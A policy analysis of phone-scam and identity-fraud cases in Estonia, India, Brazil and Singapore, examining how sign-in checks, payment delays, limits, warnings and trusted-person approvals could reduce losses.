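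Estonian phone scams usually begin with a routine errand. Omniva's *You do not need to enter Smart-ID PIN codes* (2026), a warning from Estonia's postal company, describes callers who pose as its couriers and say a registered letter has arrived from a county court. A Smart-ID request appears on the customer's phone during the call. If the customer refuses it, the caller threatens a return fee or debt collection. Other callers offer to replace an electricity meter.

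Once the victim has entered PIN1, the caller can read the victim's records on the state portal, or see balances and recent payments at the bank and prepare a transfer. Banks normally require PIN2 before money leaves an account. Because entering PIN2 creates a legally binding signature, it can also commit the victim to a contract or a loan.

Criminals value PIN1 even when they cannot steal anything with it directly. About 1,500 people let fraudsters into their accounts on the state portal, eesti.ee, by entering PIN1, according to RIA's *Situation in cyberspace*. The fraudsters wanted personal data that would make later calls more believable. RIA says this was neither a data leak nor a security flaw, because the users had entered the PINs themselves. RIA is right that the software had no flaw, but letting a stranger start a sign-in request from an unknown browser is still a design weakness.

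The next caller claims to be from the bank or the police and says the courier was a fraudster who has got into the victim's account. This is often true, because the victim has just let the fraudster in. The victim may remember entering the PIN and feel responsible. The caller then presents each further PIN entry as a way to stop or reverse the theft.

The fraud against the non-profit organisation that lost more than €120,000 followed this pattern. The first caller said he was installing an electrical switchboard, work the victim was expecting at a construction site. They agreed on an appointment, and the victim entered PIN1 when the caller asked for confirmation with Smart-ID. Callers posing as a police officer and a bank employee then reported illegal transactions and asked for both PINs several times, supposedly to undo them. According to RIA, the money left the account as a result. Each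 PIN2 the victim entered to cancel a payment must have approved one instead.

Most of the callers are human. RIA's *Cyberspace in 2025* reports that foreign call centres have recruited Estonian speakers, and that two or three of them often work together on one scam, posing for example as a health insurance employee, a bank official and a police officer. This suggests that recruitment, more than synthetic speech, explains why the language barrier no longer protects Estonians, at least on the telephone.

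A victim who believes the story may cooperate for days. In May 2026 someone posing as an Omniva employee contacted the accountant of the Estonian Artists' Association about a registered letter. Other callers then persuaded the accountant to help with a supposed secret police operation to catch the fraudsters, according to ERR News' *Police detain suspects in €700,000 Artists' Association scam*. The association lost nearly €700,000, most of which went to accounts abroad. Jaagup Toompuu, who heads the police's fraud prevention centre, said the employee handed over all the company's devices and passwords, according to ERR News' *Scammers stay one step ahead of state and businesses*. He also said police already had new cases with the same pattern.

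The thieves took money from accounts at Swedbank and SEB, as well as the accountant's own savings of about €20,000, according to bb.lv's *Estonian Artists Were Robbed of €700,000. Without Taking a Single Painting!* (2026). A bank raised the alarm on 15 May, eight days after the first call, by telephoning the association's president.

A victim can also end up in debt. Raigla (2026) reports in *Petuskeemi osaline jõudis kohtu alla* on a trial in the town of Haapsalu over a fraud in November 2024. According to the charges, false bank employees made transfers with the victim's Smart-ID codes, took out quick loans in the victim's name, and persuaded the victim to leave bank cards in a parcel locker. A young man allegedly collected the cards the same day and withdrew cash.

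A Latvian project manager at the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev escaped a phone scam. The first call was about an electricity meter. Next came a call from a supposed bank employee, then one from a supposed police officer on WhatsApp, which was supposedly harder to intercept. The project manager grew suspicious and called the bank's account manager, who confirmed that it was a scam. In this case and that of the Artists' Association, the scam ended only when someone outside the conversation became involved, which is why callers insist on secrecy.

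RIA advises people never to enter a PIN for a caller, except that a bank may ask for PIN1 if the customer made the call. A simpler rule that covers both cases would be to enter a PIN only to complete something you started yourself. This rule might still not have protected the non-profit's employee, who was expecting the switchboard appointment.

### How criminals took €1.6 million from Hekotek

Hekotek, an Estonian machinery manufacturer, lost money after criminals posing as employees of the Estonian Health Insurance Fund telephoned its chief financial officer. RIA reports that they used what they learned in that call to create a new Smart-ID account in the officer's name. They then called as bank employees and police officers, and obtained remote control of the officer's computer. From there they opened the banking application and approved payments with the new Smart-ID account. They made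 52 transfers in two hours, worth €1.6 million in total.

The criminals had chosen both PINs of the new account, so they could approve all 52 transfers without the officer. Advice about PINs could have helped only while they were setting up the account. RIA does not explain which check they passed to do so. People can set up Smart-ID with an ID card or Mobile-ID they already have, so the officer may have approved the new account by entering codes for the caller.

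A person can have Smart-ID on more than one device. Opening another account does not necessarily interrupt the old one, and the owner may not notice anything wrong.

Teder reports in *Hekoteki juht valusast küberpettusest ja suurest kahjumist* that Hekotek's chief executive, Margo Muzakko, blames instant payments for making the theft possible. Slower transfers would have given the bank more time to cancel them. But the theft also depended on the new Smart-ID account. If the bank had delayed the payments without questioning a credential created that day, it might still have released them all later.

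Hekotek recovered part of the money but still lost more than €1 million. *Глава Hekotek* (2026), in Estonia's Russian-language business paper Деловые ведомости, puts the company's 2025 operating loss at almost €4.8 million, so the fraud accounts for at least a fifth of it.

Hekotek is in a legal dispute with its former finance chief over who should bear the damage. The court had not decided the case by February 2026, and no ruling is publicly known since. *Суд разделил крупный ущерб между работодателем и бухгалтером* (Рейно, 2026) reports on what appears to be a separate case, in which the Tallinn Circuit Court found that an accountant had breached their duties in a bank fraud but could not be charged with the whole loss because the employer had been negligent. That judgment suggests that Hekotek's own controls may matter in court.

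At both Hekotek and the Artists' Association, criminals who controlled one employee's access could empty the accounts. RIA recommends that two employees confirm every invoice. This rule works best if the bank enforces it by refusing any large transfer without a second person's signature. An internal rule alone would not have stopped thieves who already had access to the banking application. The second person also has to check each payment, because a colleague who approves everything adds little protection.

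### A changed phone number in Ahmedabad

Criminals who cannot get through sign-in may find it easier to replace the credential. In India the weakest point may be the phone number on a person's Aadhaar record, because confirmation codes for many other services go to it.

Police in Ahmedabad arrested four people in April 2026 over an Aadhaar-based fraud against a businessman, who had received no one-time codes for two days. Investigators found that somebody had changed the phone number on his Aadhaar record to one the fraudsters controlled, according to a police statement in Lokmat Times' *Ahmedabad Cyber Police arrest four accused of Aadhaar-based fraud of Rs 25,000* (2026). The fraudsters used the new number to open his DigiLocker, the government's store of digital documents. They then opened a bank account in his name and borrowed 25,000 rupees, about €260.

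The changed number was useful for much more than that loan. Gujarat Samachar's *Ahmedabad cyber police bust deepfake-enabled Aadhaar fraud racket, four arrested* (2026) reports that the group also applied to several digital lenders. Police later arrested three more people, bringing the total to seven, according to Lokmat Times' *Social media photos to fake loans* (2026) and the broadcaster NDTV. NDTV reports that the group used credit reports to find people's phone numbers and creditworthiness. This let it choose victims in whose names lenders would approve large loans.

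Reports differ on when the gang used the faked face. The police statement describes an AI video made from a photograph of the victim. It mentions the video after the group had opened his documents, which suggests that they used it to open the bank account. Gujarat Samachar and NDTV report that the gang used a blinking video to pass the face check when it changed the phone number. Both may be true. If the video passed the check at the number change, UIDAI must fix its update procedure, and if it passed at the account opening, the bank must fix its own procedure.

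Besides the deepfake, the gang needed a way to change the phone number. It used an Aadhaar update kit, the equipment that authorised operators use to amend records. Three of the four people first arrested ran or worked with Common Service Centres, local shops that provide government services, and police allege that two of them supplied kits for commission. A better face check would have made the fraud harder, and so would a system that flagged kits being used to change numbers far from where they belonged or at unusual hours.

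### Changing the number in the Aadhaar app

Most people who change their phone number do so honestly, and UIDAI has made the change easier. UIDAI says the holder enters a code sent to the new number, passes a face check and pays a fee in the Aadhaar app. Onmanorama (2025) reports a fee of 75 rupees and two face scans, one to register in the app and another to confirm the change.

The code proves only that the applicant controls the new number, which a criminal would too. The earlier code adds protection for users who have already registered in the app with the old number. For other users, protection depends almost entirely on the face check.

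About one million people had changed their number in the app by mid-February 2026, according to UIDAI's *Aadhaar App sees strong public adoption and everyday utility* (2026). That was less than three months after Onmanorama described the service, so people were making roughly 12,500 changes a day. The share of changes that are fraudulent is unknown, but if it were one in 10,000, about 100 people would have lost control of their number.

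Few people use the biometric lock that the Home Ministry recommends. TaxGuru's *Aadhaar App sees strong public adoption and everyday utility* (2026) reports that 357,000 users had locked or unlocked their biometrics in the app, which is under 3% of its almost 14 million downloads. Other Aadhaar holders may have used the lock through UIDAI's other channels.

### Taking over phone lines in Brazil

In a phone-line takeover, the criminal gets the telephone company to move the victim's number to a SIM card in the criminal's phone. The victim's phone loses its signal, and calls and codes go to the criminal, even though the number on record stays the same.

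There is only weak evidence for the Brazilian case of April 2026, in which a group reportedly used AI-generated faces to do this. The OECD summary doesn't give the number of victims or the sum of money involved, and no police statement is known to confirm the case.

In 2025, ENCCLA, Brazil's national strategy against corruption and money laundering, proposed that telephone companies require a biometric check before activating a SIM card and that the authorities limit the number of lines per CPF. The biometric check would make it harder to register lines in other people's names. But the group in the OECD summary reportedly passed this kind of check, so the telephone companies' checks would need the same testing against deepfakes as a bank's.

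A criminal who steals a phone number also gets the victim's bank account if the bank resets passwords by text message. A stolen number is less useful to a criminal in Estonia, because Mobile-ID's keys are on the original SIM card and a new card for the same number does not contain them.

Brazilian criminals often don't need to take over the victim's phone line or pass a face check. ENCCLA calls the fake bank call centre the main banking scam in the country. In one version, the caller poses as the manager of the victim's own branch, quotes leaked personal data and makes the branch's number appear on the victim's phone. As in the Estonian scam, the caller claims there is suspicious activity on the account and that urgent steps are needed to protect it, but the Brazilian victim carries out the transactions in their own banking app.

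### What each defence stops

Defences at sign-in and approval address different attacks, and a service that adopts only one will usually leave a gap.

| Defence | Stolen password | Fake website | Caller who wants an approval | Stolen or changed phone number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time code by text | Strong | Weak, because the victim types the code into the site | Weak, because the victim reads the code out | None, because the criminal receives the code |
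| Number matching | Strong unless the user guesses | Weak, because the site can show the number | Weak, because the caller can read it out | Strong if the approval app does not depend on the number |
| Changing QR code | Strong | Partial, because a site can pass on a fresh code | Strong if the victim has only a phone call to go on | Strong if the approval app does not depend on the number |
| Passkey | Strong | Strong | Strong unless the caller controls the victim's computer | Strong unless the number is enough to recover the account |
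| Waiting period and notice after a change | None | Limits what a new device can do | Limits what a new device can do | Strong if the notice reaches the owner |
| Bank-app notice of a genuine call | None | None | Helps only against false bank staff | None |

One-time codes are still widespread because they work on any phone. The Singapore Police Force describes messages from scammers posing as couriers who ask for a small redelivery fee. Some victims type their codes into a fake site, and the criminals then add the victims' cards to a phone wallet or log in to their bank accounts from another device. The police report that losses to phishing scams fell from S$30.0 million in the first half of 2025 to S$9.6 million in the first half of 2026.

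Number matching, in which the user must pick or type a number shown at sign-in, was a response to criminals who send repeated requests until somebody taps "approve". A user who guesses has a one-in-three chance of picking correctly from three numbers, and about a one-in-a-hundred chance of typing the right two digits. Neither version helps if a criminal calls the victim and tells them the number.

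A QR code can tie the approval to the screen where the sign-in began. In 2025 SK ID Solutions introduced a Smart-ID procedure that does this. The bank's page shows a code that changes every second, and the customer scans it with the app instead of typing a personal code and waiting for a request. A victim who is only on the phone with a fake courier has no code to scan, so the scammer's usual first call no longer works. A criminal could still lure the victim to a website that displays a fresh copy of the code, but that takes more preparation and requires a site that the authorities can block.

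The protection is incomplete while services still accept the old procedure. Omniva's July 2026 warning describes requests that simply appear on the customer's phone, so criminals could still use the old procedure then. Banks and ministries would have to switch it off, at least for sign-ins from unknown devices, to protect Estonians from that call.

A passkey works only at the web address where the user created it. The browser enforces this, so a fake page at a different address gets no usable signature, however convincing it looks. The key stays on the user's device or in an account that synchronises the user's devices. When someone uses a passkey on their phone to sign in on a nearby computer, the two devices also check over Bluetooth that they are close together, a test that a caller in another country cannot pass.

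Singapore's Government Technology Agency introduced passkeys for Singpass on 1 July 2026. Users unlock them with a fingerprint, a face or their six-digit Singpass passcode. Passkeys cannot have caused the earlier fall in phishing losses, because the police figures end on 30 June. Singpass still accepts its older sign-in methods, so a fake site can leave out the passkey option and ask for credentials it can steal. Passkeys will bring their full benefit only when users who have one can no longer sign in without it, and that requires a safe way to help people who lose their phones.

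Passkeys and QR codes also fail when the criminal is operating the victim's own computer, as at Hekotek, because the website is genuine, the computer is the usual one, and the victim may willingly unlock the key.

India has changed both its rules and its payment network. Reserve Bank of India directions that took effect in April 2026 require at least two distinct factors for digital payments, and for most payments one of them must be unique to the transaction. Text-message codes remain legal, but banks may use other methods. The factors must also be independent, so that defeating one does not weaken the other. The Ahmedabad case shows why this matters, because the gang used a faked face and an insider's kit to get a phone number, then used the number to get the codes, so what looked like two factors amounted to one. However, the directions apply to payments, not to opening an account or taking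 out a loan, which is what the gang did.

NPCI made a simpler change in October 2025, when it stopped individuals from requesting money from each other on UPI. Fraudsters used to send such a request, describe it as a refund, and receive the money when the victim entered a PIN. Users no longer have to recognise this trick when it comes from an individual's account, though shops and other businesses can still send requests.

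### Waiting periods and notices

After a change of phone, number or credential, a service can delay risky actions and warn the owner in the meantime. Singapore's banks agreed in 2022 to wait at least 12 hours before activating a new digital token, and to notify the customer's existing phone number or email address when somebody asks to change either.

How well this works depends on whether a person who would object hears about the change in time. At Hekotek, the thieves finished in two hours, so a 12-hour wait on the new Smart-ID account would have held up every transfer. In Ahmedabad, the victim became suspicious after two days without receiving codes. A 12-hour wait would have been over by then, but a message to the old number could have alerted him within minutes. At the Artists' Association, neither measure would have helped much, because the accountant believed the callers were police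 and would probably have ignored the notice or asked the callers about it.

The notice must also go somewhere the criminal does not control. If somebody changes the number on an Aadhaar record, the victim still has the old SIM card and can read a text sent to it. In a phone-line takeover, that text would go to the criminal, so the bank should use its app, email or the post. Indian telecoms rules also require a customer who has replaced a SIM card to wait seven days before moving the number to another company.

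At 12,500 changes a day, a three-day wait would inconvenience many honest people, leaving more than 37,000 at any moment without full use of their new number. Some of them have lost a phone and urgently need a benefit payment. UIDAI could reduce this inconvenience by letting the new number work at once and telling any bank that requests e-KYC how recently the number changed. If it changed two days ago, the bank could ask a new customer to visit a branch before lending. Banks could also use this information to set lower transfer limits for new devices.

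### Confirming that a call is genuine

Major retail banks in Singapore now send an in-app notice at the start of each call they make, so customers can check whether a caller is really from the bank. A frightened customer may not realise the notice is missing, though. Criminals can also pose as someone other than the bank, and in Singapore's official-impersonation scams the first caller often claims to be from a telephone or insurance company. The police plan to pilot a single recognisable prefix for their own calls to the public, which would help people check callers who claim to be police.

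Estonian telephone companies now block tens of millions of calls a year and have worked together against callers who fake local numbers. In response, criminals have turned to foreign numbers, and one person may receive eight to ten such calls in a row. Telia, one of the companies, uses a robot to answer some of them so that the fraudsters lose time and pay for the call.

Warnings about impersonators also make real officials' work harder. Risto Sepp, an Estonian bailiff, told ERR News that some people doubt him even when he shows official identification. An authority that teaches people to distrust callers should also give them an easy way to verify real ones, such as a published number to call back or a message in the official app.

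### Victims who intend to pay

None of these defences stops a victim who intends to make the payment. Someone who believes that the money must go to a "safety account" will use their own phone and passkey to sign in to the genuine site and approve the exact amount. In Singapore, where victims make the transfer themselves in most scams, phishing accounted for only about 2% of the money lost to scams in the first half of 2026.

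Better approvals could save a larger share in Estonia, where scam calls made up 37% of losses in 2025 and many of them depended on a PIN. The 37% is an upper limit because some of those victims made the transfers themselves, and criminals who could no longer collect PINs would probably ask for ordinary transfers instead. Toompuu's account of the Artists' Association shows how thoroughly such a victim can be convinced, as the employee was still sure of helping the police after the money had gone.

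## Choosing delays, limits and warnings for transfers

When a criminal has deceived a customer into making a payment, the bank can still slow the customer down with friction, which is any delay, limit, warning or extra check before a payment goes through. The designers of instant payments deliberately removed most friction, and regulators are now deciding how much to restore and for which payments.

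| Friction | What it does | Fraud it suits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit by device, hour or amount | Caps the loss per transfer or per day | Stolen credentials, robbery | The criminal can return the next day |
| Waiting period after a change | Delays the use of a new payee, limit or phone number | Account takeover, short scam calls | A patient caller plans around it |
| Hold on an unusual transfer | Keeps the money in the account while the customer reconsiders | Sudden large losses | Transfers kept just under the trigger |
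| Savings lock | Puts part of the balance out of reach of online banking | Stolen credentials, remote control of a computer | The victim can unlock it |
| Warning | Tells the payer about a risk on screen | Victims who already have doubts | The caller explains it away |
| Extra face check | Makes the payer show their own face | Stolen credentials, rented accounts | The deceived victim passes it |
| Call or order from the bank or police | Lets somebody question the victim or block the account | Victims under long pressure | Takes staff time |

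### Limits on devices, hours and amounts

Since November 2024, Brazilian banks have had to limit Pix payments from devices the customer has not registered to R$200 each and R$1,000 a day in total, according to Banco Central do Brasil. Customers also need a registered device to create, move or delete a Pix key. A thief with a stolen password can therefore take at most R$1,000 a day from each account through Pix, unless the thief also registers a phone.

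The device limit does little for most Pix fraud victims, who make the payment themselves, normally from their own registered phones. It can affect only some of the 3% of reported cases that are unauthorised, although these may account for more than 3% of the money lost.

In 2021, Brazil began limiting night transfers, initially to R$1,000 between 8 pm and 6 am, partly to make it less profitable to kidnap people and force them to pay. Banks must now base each customer's limits only on that person's risk profile and behaviour. Customers can set their own Pix limit to zero, and a bank may lower it, even to zero, if the phone's location service is off.

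A third Brazilian cap, R$15,000 per transaction, applies to institutions that lack central-bank authorisation or that connect to the financial network through an outside technology provider. The settlement system has rejected larger payments from them since September 2025. The cap protects against weak institutions more than against callers who deceive customers.

In July 2026 POSB, a brand of the Singapore bank DBS, lowered the daily limit on its payroll and work-permit accounts to S$7,000, and customers cannot raise it. Standing instructions also count towards the limit. At that rate a criminal would need ten days to take S$66,643, the average loss to official impersonation in the first half of 2026. A caller cannot talk the victim into changing a fixed limit, but a customer with a large bill has to spread the payment over several days.

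EU law gives Estonians a weaker protection, a maximum they can set for their instant transfers. They may change it at any time before a payment, so a caller can ask the victim to raise it.

### Waiting periods for new payees

Scam victims have usually never paid the mule account before. Delaying the first payment to a new payee therefore affects most bank transfer scams, even when the victim fully believes the scammer.

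DBS's *Cooling Period for selected digibank transactions* describes a 12-hour wait after a customer adds a recipient, raises a transfer limit or changes an email address or phone number. The bank sends alerts to the old contact details during the wait. Customers can still pay existing recipients within their existing limits, and can lower a limit immediately. Anyone who urgently needs to transfer more than the limit can do so at a branch, where a clerk can ask questions.

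Standard Chartered introduced the same wait for contact details in August 2026 and for new payees and higher limits on 13 September. In April, the Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) had described the wait for new payees as a Singaporean requirement. At least one major bank had not yet applied it, so earlier Singaporean figures cannot show its full effect.

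### Holds on transfers that drain an account

Singapore's hold on large transfers began as a defence against phishing, meant to stop criminals from emptying an account without the owner's knowledge. Under a loss-sharing framework that the Monetary Authority of Singapore announced in October 2024, banks must block a suspicious transaction above S$25,000 or hold it for 24 hours if the account is being drained (Tham, 2024, *Financial institutions, telcos to be accountable to scam victims*).

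Seven major banks extended the idea to victims who make the transfer themselves. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025) describes the rule for accounts with at least S$50,000. If a transfer plus the previous 24 hours' withdrawals would take out more than half of the balance, the bank holds or rejects that transfer and every later one. The customer sees a notice in the banking app or website and can cancel. Otherwise, the bank releases a held payment after 24 hours.

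Customers cannot approve a payee in advance to avoid the hold, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025). This prevents a caller from having the victim approve the mule account the day before. The hold can also delay a transfer to the customer's own account at another bank, because a bank cannot see who owns accounts elsewhere. Fintech News Singapore reports that customers complained about such delays in letters to The Straits Times. Standing instructions and payments to recognised billing organisations are exempt, and a customer with an urgent payment can verify it at a branch, at an ATM or by phone, depending on the bank.

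A patient criminal can still stay below the trigger. For example, a victim could empty an account holding S$200,000 by sending S$100,000, S$50,000, S$25,000 and S$25,000 on four successive days. Each of the first three transfers is exactly half the balance at the time, and the remaining S$25,000 is below the rule's minimum balance. Other surveillance might notice the pattern, but this rule would never apply. A victim with more than about S$133,000 in one account could also lose the average amount for official impersonation in a single transfer without triggering the rule.

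The banks chose the S$50,000 minimum to limit false alarms. They apply the threshold to each account separately, so the rule does not protect a person with three accounts of S$40,000 each.

UK regulations from 2024 let a bank hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The bank must tell the customer why, and can use the time to contact the recipient's bank or the police. The hold depends on the bank's judgement about each payment, whereas Singapore's rule begins with a fixed sum.

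Estonian banks have less room to delay transfers, because a euro instant transfer must arrive within ten seconds. A bank can refuse a payment it suspects is fraudulent, but it cannot accept one and then hold it overnight while the customer reconsiders.

### India's one-hour delay

In April 2026 the Reserve Bank of India proposed a one-hour delay on most account-to-account transfers above 10,000 rupees (about €100). The payer's bank would set the money aside, the payer could cancel for any reason, and the bank would ask for reconfirmation if the payment looked unusual. Merchant payments and recurring payments would still go through immediately.

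The threshold was well chosen because it would have left small daily payments alone and still covered almost all the losses. Payments above 10,000 rupees make up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money, so the average fraud above the threshold is about 80 times as large as the average below it. But the threshold applied to each transaction, which gives criminals a reason to split payments. Digital-arrest victims lost an average of about 295,000 rupees between January and August 2026, based on the complaints and losses in Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026). Thirty transfers of just under 10,000 rupees would cover that sum. A limit on the daily total would be harder to avoid.

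The proposal also let payers exempt a particular payment or payee. The Reserve Bank of India itself listed this as a drawback, since fraudsters could persuade victims to use the exemption. The other drawbacks it listed were the cost of changing every bank's systems, the conflict with the purpose of instant payment, and customers' confusion about why only some payments are delayed.

The central bank's draft directions of 23 November 2026 do not include the mandatory hour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). They rely on controls that customers choose to use. IANS's *RBI proposes ‘Stop Switch’ for bank customers to block digital payments* (2026) reports that the directions would take effect on 1 July 2027, or earlier at banks that are ready.

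### How long a delay needs to be

A simple model shows what a delay can achieve. Let *h* be the number of hours within which half of the victims realise that they have been deceived. Assume that victims who are still deceived keep realising at the same rate. After *h* hours half are still deceived, after 2*h* hours a quarter, and after *T* hours a share of 2^(−*T*/*h*). If everyone who realises in time cancels, a delay of *T* hours stops this share of the fraud:

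1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)

| Delay | Half realise within 6 hours | Half realise within 24 hours | Half realise within 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 12 hours | 75% | 29% | 7% |
| 24 hours | 94% | 50% | 13% |
| 72 hours | over 99% | 88% | 34% |

These values of *h* are illustrations, because no country is known to publish how long victims take to realise they have been defrauded. Six hours might suit someone who paid during a single call and then told a relative. For the Estonian Artists' Association, whose accountant believed fraudsters posing as police for days, 120 hours would be closer. India's proposed one-hour delay would stop half of all fraud only if half of the victims realised within an hour.

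Banks should apply the formula to each kind of victim separately. Suppose half the victims have an *h* of 6 hours and the other half, who are under long pressure, have an *h* of 120 hours. A 12-hour delay then stops 41% of the cases. If the second group loses four-fifths of the money, the delay saves only 20% of the money.

The assumption of a constant rate is probably the weakest part of the model. Victims often realise they are being defrauded after a particular event, such as a conversation with a colleague or a call from the bank, and a delay is useful mainly if it makes such an event more likely. A caller who knows about a 12-hour wait can also tell the victim to expect it, then stay in contact until it ends, which raises *h*. The Reserve Bank of India argued that a delay breaks the fraudster's psychological control. That seems plausible after a short call, but less so for a digital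 arrest that lasts for days.

Investment scams are even harder to stop with delays. If half of the victims take 30 days to realise they have been scammed, a 24-hour delay stops about 2% of the payments. Delays therefore do little to reduce a large part of the losses in Singapore and most of those in India.

### The cost in delayed genuine payments

Most of the payments that a rule delays are genuine. Brazil has about 6.5 reported frauds per 100,000 Pix payments. If half the victims realise within six hours that they have been defrauded, delaying every payment by 12 hours would stop 4.9 of those 6.5 frauds, or one for about every 20,500 payments delayed.

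Delaying only certain payments would hold up fewer legitimate ones. According to Banco Central do Brasil, payments between individuals made up 44% of Pix transactions in 2025, and 21% of those were for R$200 or more. Delaying payments between individuals of at least R$200 would therefore affect about 9% of all payments, or 20 million a day. The table assumes that 60% of reported frauds fall in this group. Its last row also assumes that a fifth of the payments in the group, but all of the frauds, go to new recipients.

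| Payments delayed for 12 hours | Share of all payments | Genuine payments delayed per fraud stopped (*h* = 6) | Genuine payments delayed per fraud stopped (*h* = 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 20,500 | 230,000 |
| Between individuals, R$200 or more | 9.2% | 3,200 | 35,000 |
| The same, to new recipients only | 1.8% | 630 | 7,100 |

The 60% and the one-fifth are guesses that a central bank could replace with its own data. If a 12-hour delay costs an honest payer R$1 in inconvenience on average, the rule in the last row is worthwhile when the average fraud it stops exceeds R$630 for victims who realise quickly, and R$7,100 for victims under pressure. These thresholds depend heavily on the value put on the inconvenience. Delaying a birthday gift does almost no harm, but delaying a deposit may lose somebody a flat. Singapore's banks advise customers to plan time-sensitive payments,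 such as share purchases, in advance.

Delaying first payments above a daily total therefore looks like the least burdensome general rule. Longer holds make sense only when other evidence already makes a payment suspicious.

### Warnings

Some Brazilian banks, on their own initiative, show a scam alert before the customer authorises a Pix payment. The alert describes something unusual about the payment, such as a new recipient, a recipient with many fraud markings or a very large amount.

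Even a very good warning system produces mostly false warnings. If a bank warned about 1% of Pix payments, and every fraud fell within that 1%, only about one warning in 154 would concern a fraud. A customer who has dismissed many false warnings is likely to dismiss a true one. More specific warnings help. Unlike a general "beware of scams" message, a warning that the recipient already has several fraud markings gives the payer a fact that the caller has to explain.

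Most of the experimental evidence comes from settings other than bank transfers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined how people responded to more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing sites, but past about 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates. People evidently respond to warnings, and their response depends strongly on the type of warning. However, browser users normally have nobody on the telephone telling them to continue, as victims of impersonation fraud may.

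Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2022) studied fraud more directly in *Can educational interventions reduce susceptibility to financial fraud?* In two online experiments, short lessons made people less willing to invest in fraudulent offers, but not less willing to invest in general. The effect lasted at least three months, but only if participants received a reminder. This supports a brief warning at the time of payment, though the offers were invented and participants were not under pressure.

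Singapore has tried giving people practice with simulated scam calls instead of written warnings. Its National Simulated Scams Exercise, a pilot that ran from March to August 2026, used automated calls based on the scripts of official-impersonation scams. The Singapore Police Force said close to 5,000 people had taken part by late August. To test whether this works, the organisers could call participants again months later and compare their responses with those of people who had signed up but not yet taken part.

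Banks could test warnings on real payments at little cost by showing randomly chosen customers different wordings and comparing later fraud reports. In the Brazilian illustration, detecting a 10% fall in fraud would take about 230,000 warned payments per group. Pix would produce that many in a few hours, but the bank would then have to wait weeks for victims to report.

### Vietnam's face check on larger transfers

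Since July 2024 Vietnamese banks have had to match the payer's face before a transfer above 10 million dong (about US$400), and before any further transfer once the day's total passes 20 million. The State Bank of Vietnam reported half as many fraud cases in August 2024 as in an average month from January to July, and said the number of accounts receiving fraud money had fallen by about 72%.

A face check probably won't stop a deceived victim, who is present and willing to show their face, but it does stop a criminal who has only stolen a password. It also hinders a gang that has bought somebody else's account, because the owner has to pass the check each time the gang moves a large sum. This may explain why the number of receiving accounts fell by more than the number of cases.

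One month is a short test, and gangs may have needed time to adapt by splitting payments or keeping account owners at hand. Vietnamese banks were also checking customers' details against government identity records during the same period, so the result cannot be attributed to the face check alone. The system's effectiveness also depends on how well it resists deepfakes.

### Savings locks and stop switches

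Singapore's Money Lock lets customers set aside part of their savings so that nobody can transfer it online. Unlocking it usually takes a visit to a branch or an ATM. By June 2026 about 589,000 customers, roughly one resident in ten, had locked close to S$49 billion, an average of S$83,000 each. The users are probably more careful and wealthier than average, so comparing their losses with other people's would exaggerate the benefit.

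The lock works best against a criminal who has taken over an account. A victim who believes the police want the money can still unlock it at a branch, but the trip takes time and a clerk may ask why.

India's draft directions would require banks to offer an emergency switch that lets customers block all future outgoing payments at once. According to Business Standard, the switch would also prevent new payment mandates and stop the account being linked to new UPI apps, but money could still come in. Existing mandates and loan instalments would continue. Customers must suspect something before they use the switch, and the Reserve Bank of India's April paper described fraud through account takeover as negligible. For most Indian victims, the switch will therefore matter only after they realise they are being defrauded, when they could also simply stop paying. It would help more in a case like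 Hekotek's, in which criminals controlled a computer and could continue without the victim's involvement.

In the first half of 2026, Singapore's compulsory savings scheme, the Central Provident Fund, added a similar switch for members aged 55 and over. It disables online access and stops withdrawals. Members who do not plan to take money out soon can use a separate withdrawal lock as a precaution.

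### Bringing in another person

Several victims in India and Estonia escaped or stopped paying only when somebody outside the conversation became involved. Under India's draft, a customer could add such a check by naming a trusted person and choosing a threshold. For any transfer above it, the bank would send the trusted person the amount, the recipient's name and account number, and any note the customer wrote. The bank would cancel the payment unless the trusted person agreed within an hour.

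The most important difference from Singapore's hold is that an Indian payment would fail if the trusted person did nothing. A held payment in Singapore goes through if the customer does nothing, so a victim who still believes the caller only has to wait. The drawback of the Indian default is that a genuine payment can also fail because the trusted person is asleep.

The April proposal would have made the trusted person compulsory for people aged 70 and over and people with disabilities, for transfers above 50,000 rupees. Payments above that amount make up about 92% of the money in reported frauds. The November draft makes the trusted person voluntary for everyone, so customers can keep their payments private from relatives and are not forced to rely on someone who may be exploiting them. However, few people expect to be deceived, so few may sign up.

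UPI payments are excluded. Reported UPI fraud was under a twentieth of India's cyber-fraud losses, so this gap is smaller than it seems. But if bank transfers require a relative's approval and UPI payments do not, some fraudulent callers will switch to UPI and ask for smaller payments over several days.

Singapore's Central Provident Fund lets members name up to two trusted contacts, who receive copies of notices about important transactions but cannot block the transactions.

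### Calls from the police and restriction orders

Bank staff and police officers can also contact a victim directly. In the first half of 2026, Singapore's police and partner banks sent more than 11,700 text messages to over 9,180 people they had identified as likely victims. The police estimate that this averted S$99.5 million in losses, or about S$10,800 per person. Such estimates assume that the victims would otherwise have paid, which nobody can observe.

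Some victims refuse to believe the police when told they are being scammed. Since July 2025, Singapore's Protection from Scams Act has let the police order banks to restrict a victim's accounts without going to court. An order lasts about a month at a time, and the victim can still get money for living expenses. The police issued 18 orders in the 12 months to 30 June 2026, while about 34,500 people reported scams. That is roughly one order for every 1,900 cases, or one for every 164 cases of official impersonation.

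So few orders cannot have changed the national figures, but the power to issue them may make it easier for officers to persuade people. It is also the only measure in this section that can stop a convinced victim from sending money for weeks. In the model, if half of victims realise within 120 hours that they are being scammed, 28 days is enough for about 98% to do so. But the state is then overriding an adult's decision about their own money, which is a good reason to use the power rarely and publish the number of orders.

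In a digital-arrest case, India's Supreme Court called on banks to identify transactions that do not fit a customer's past behaviour and to temporarily suspend suspicious transfers, according to Business Standard.

### Singapore's figures before and after the hold

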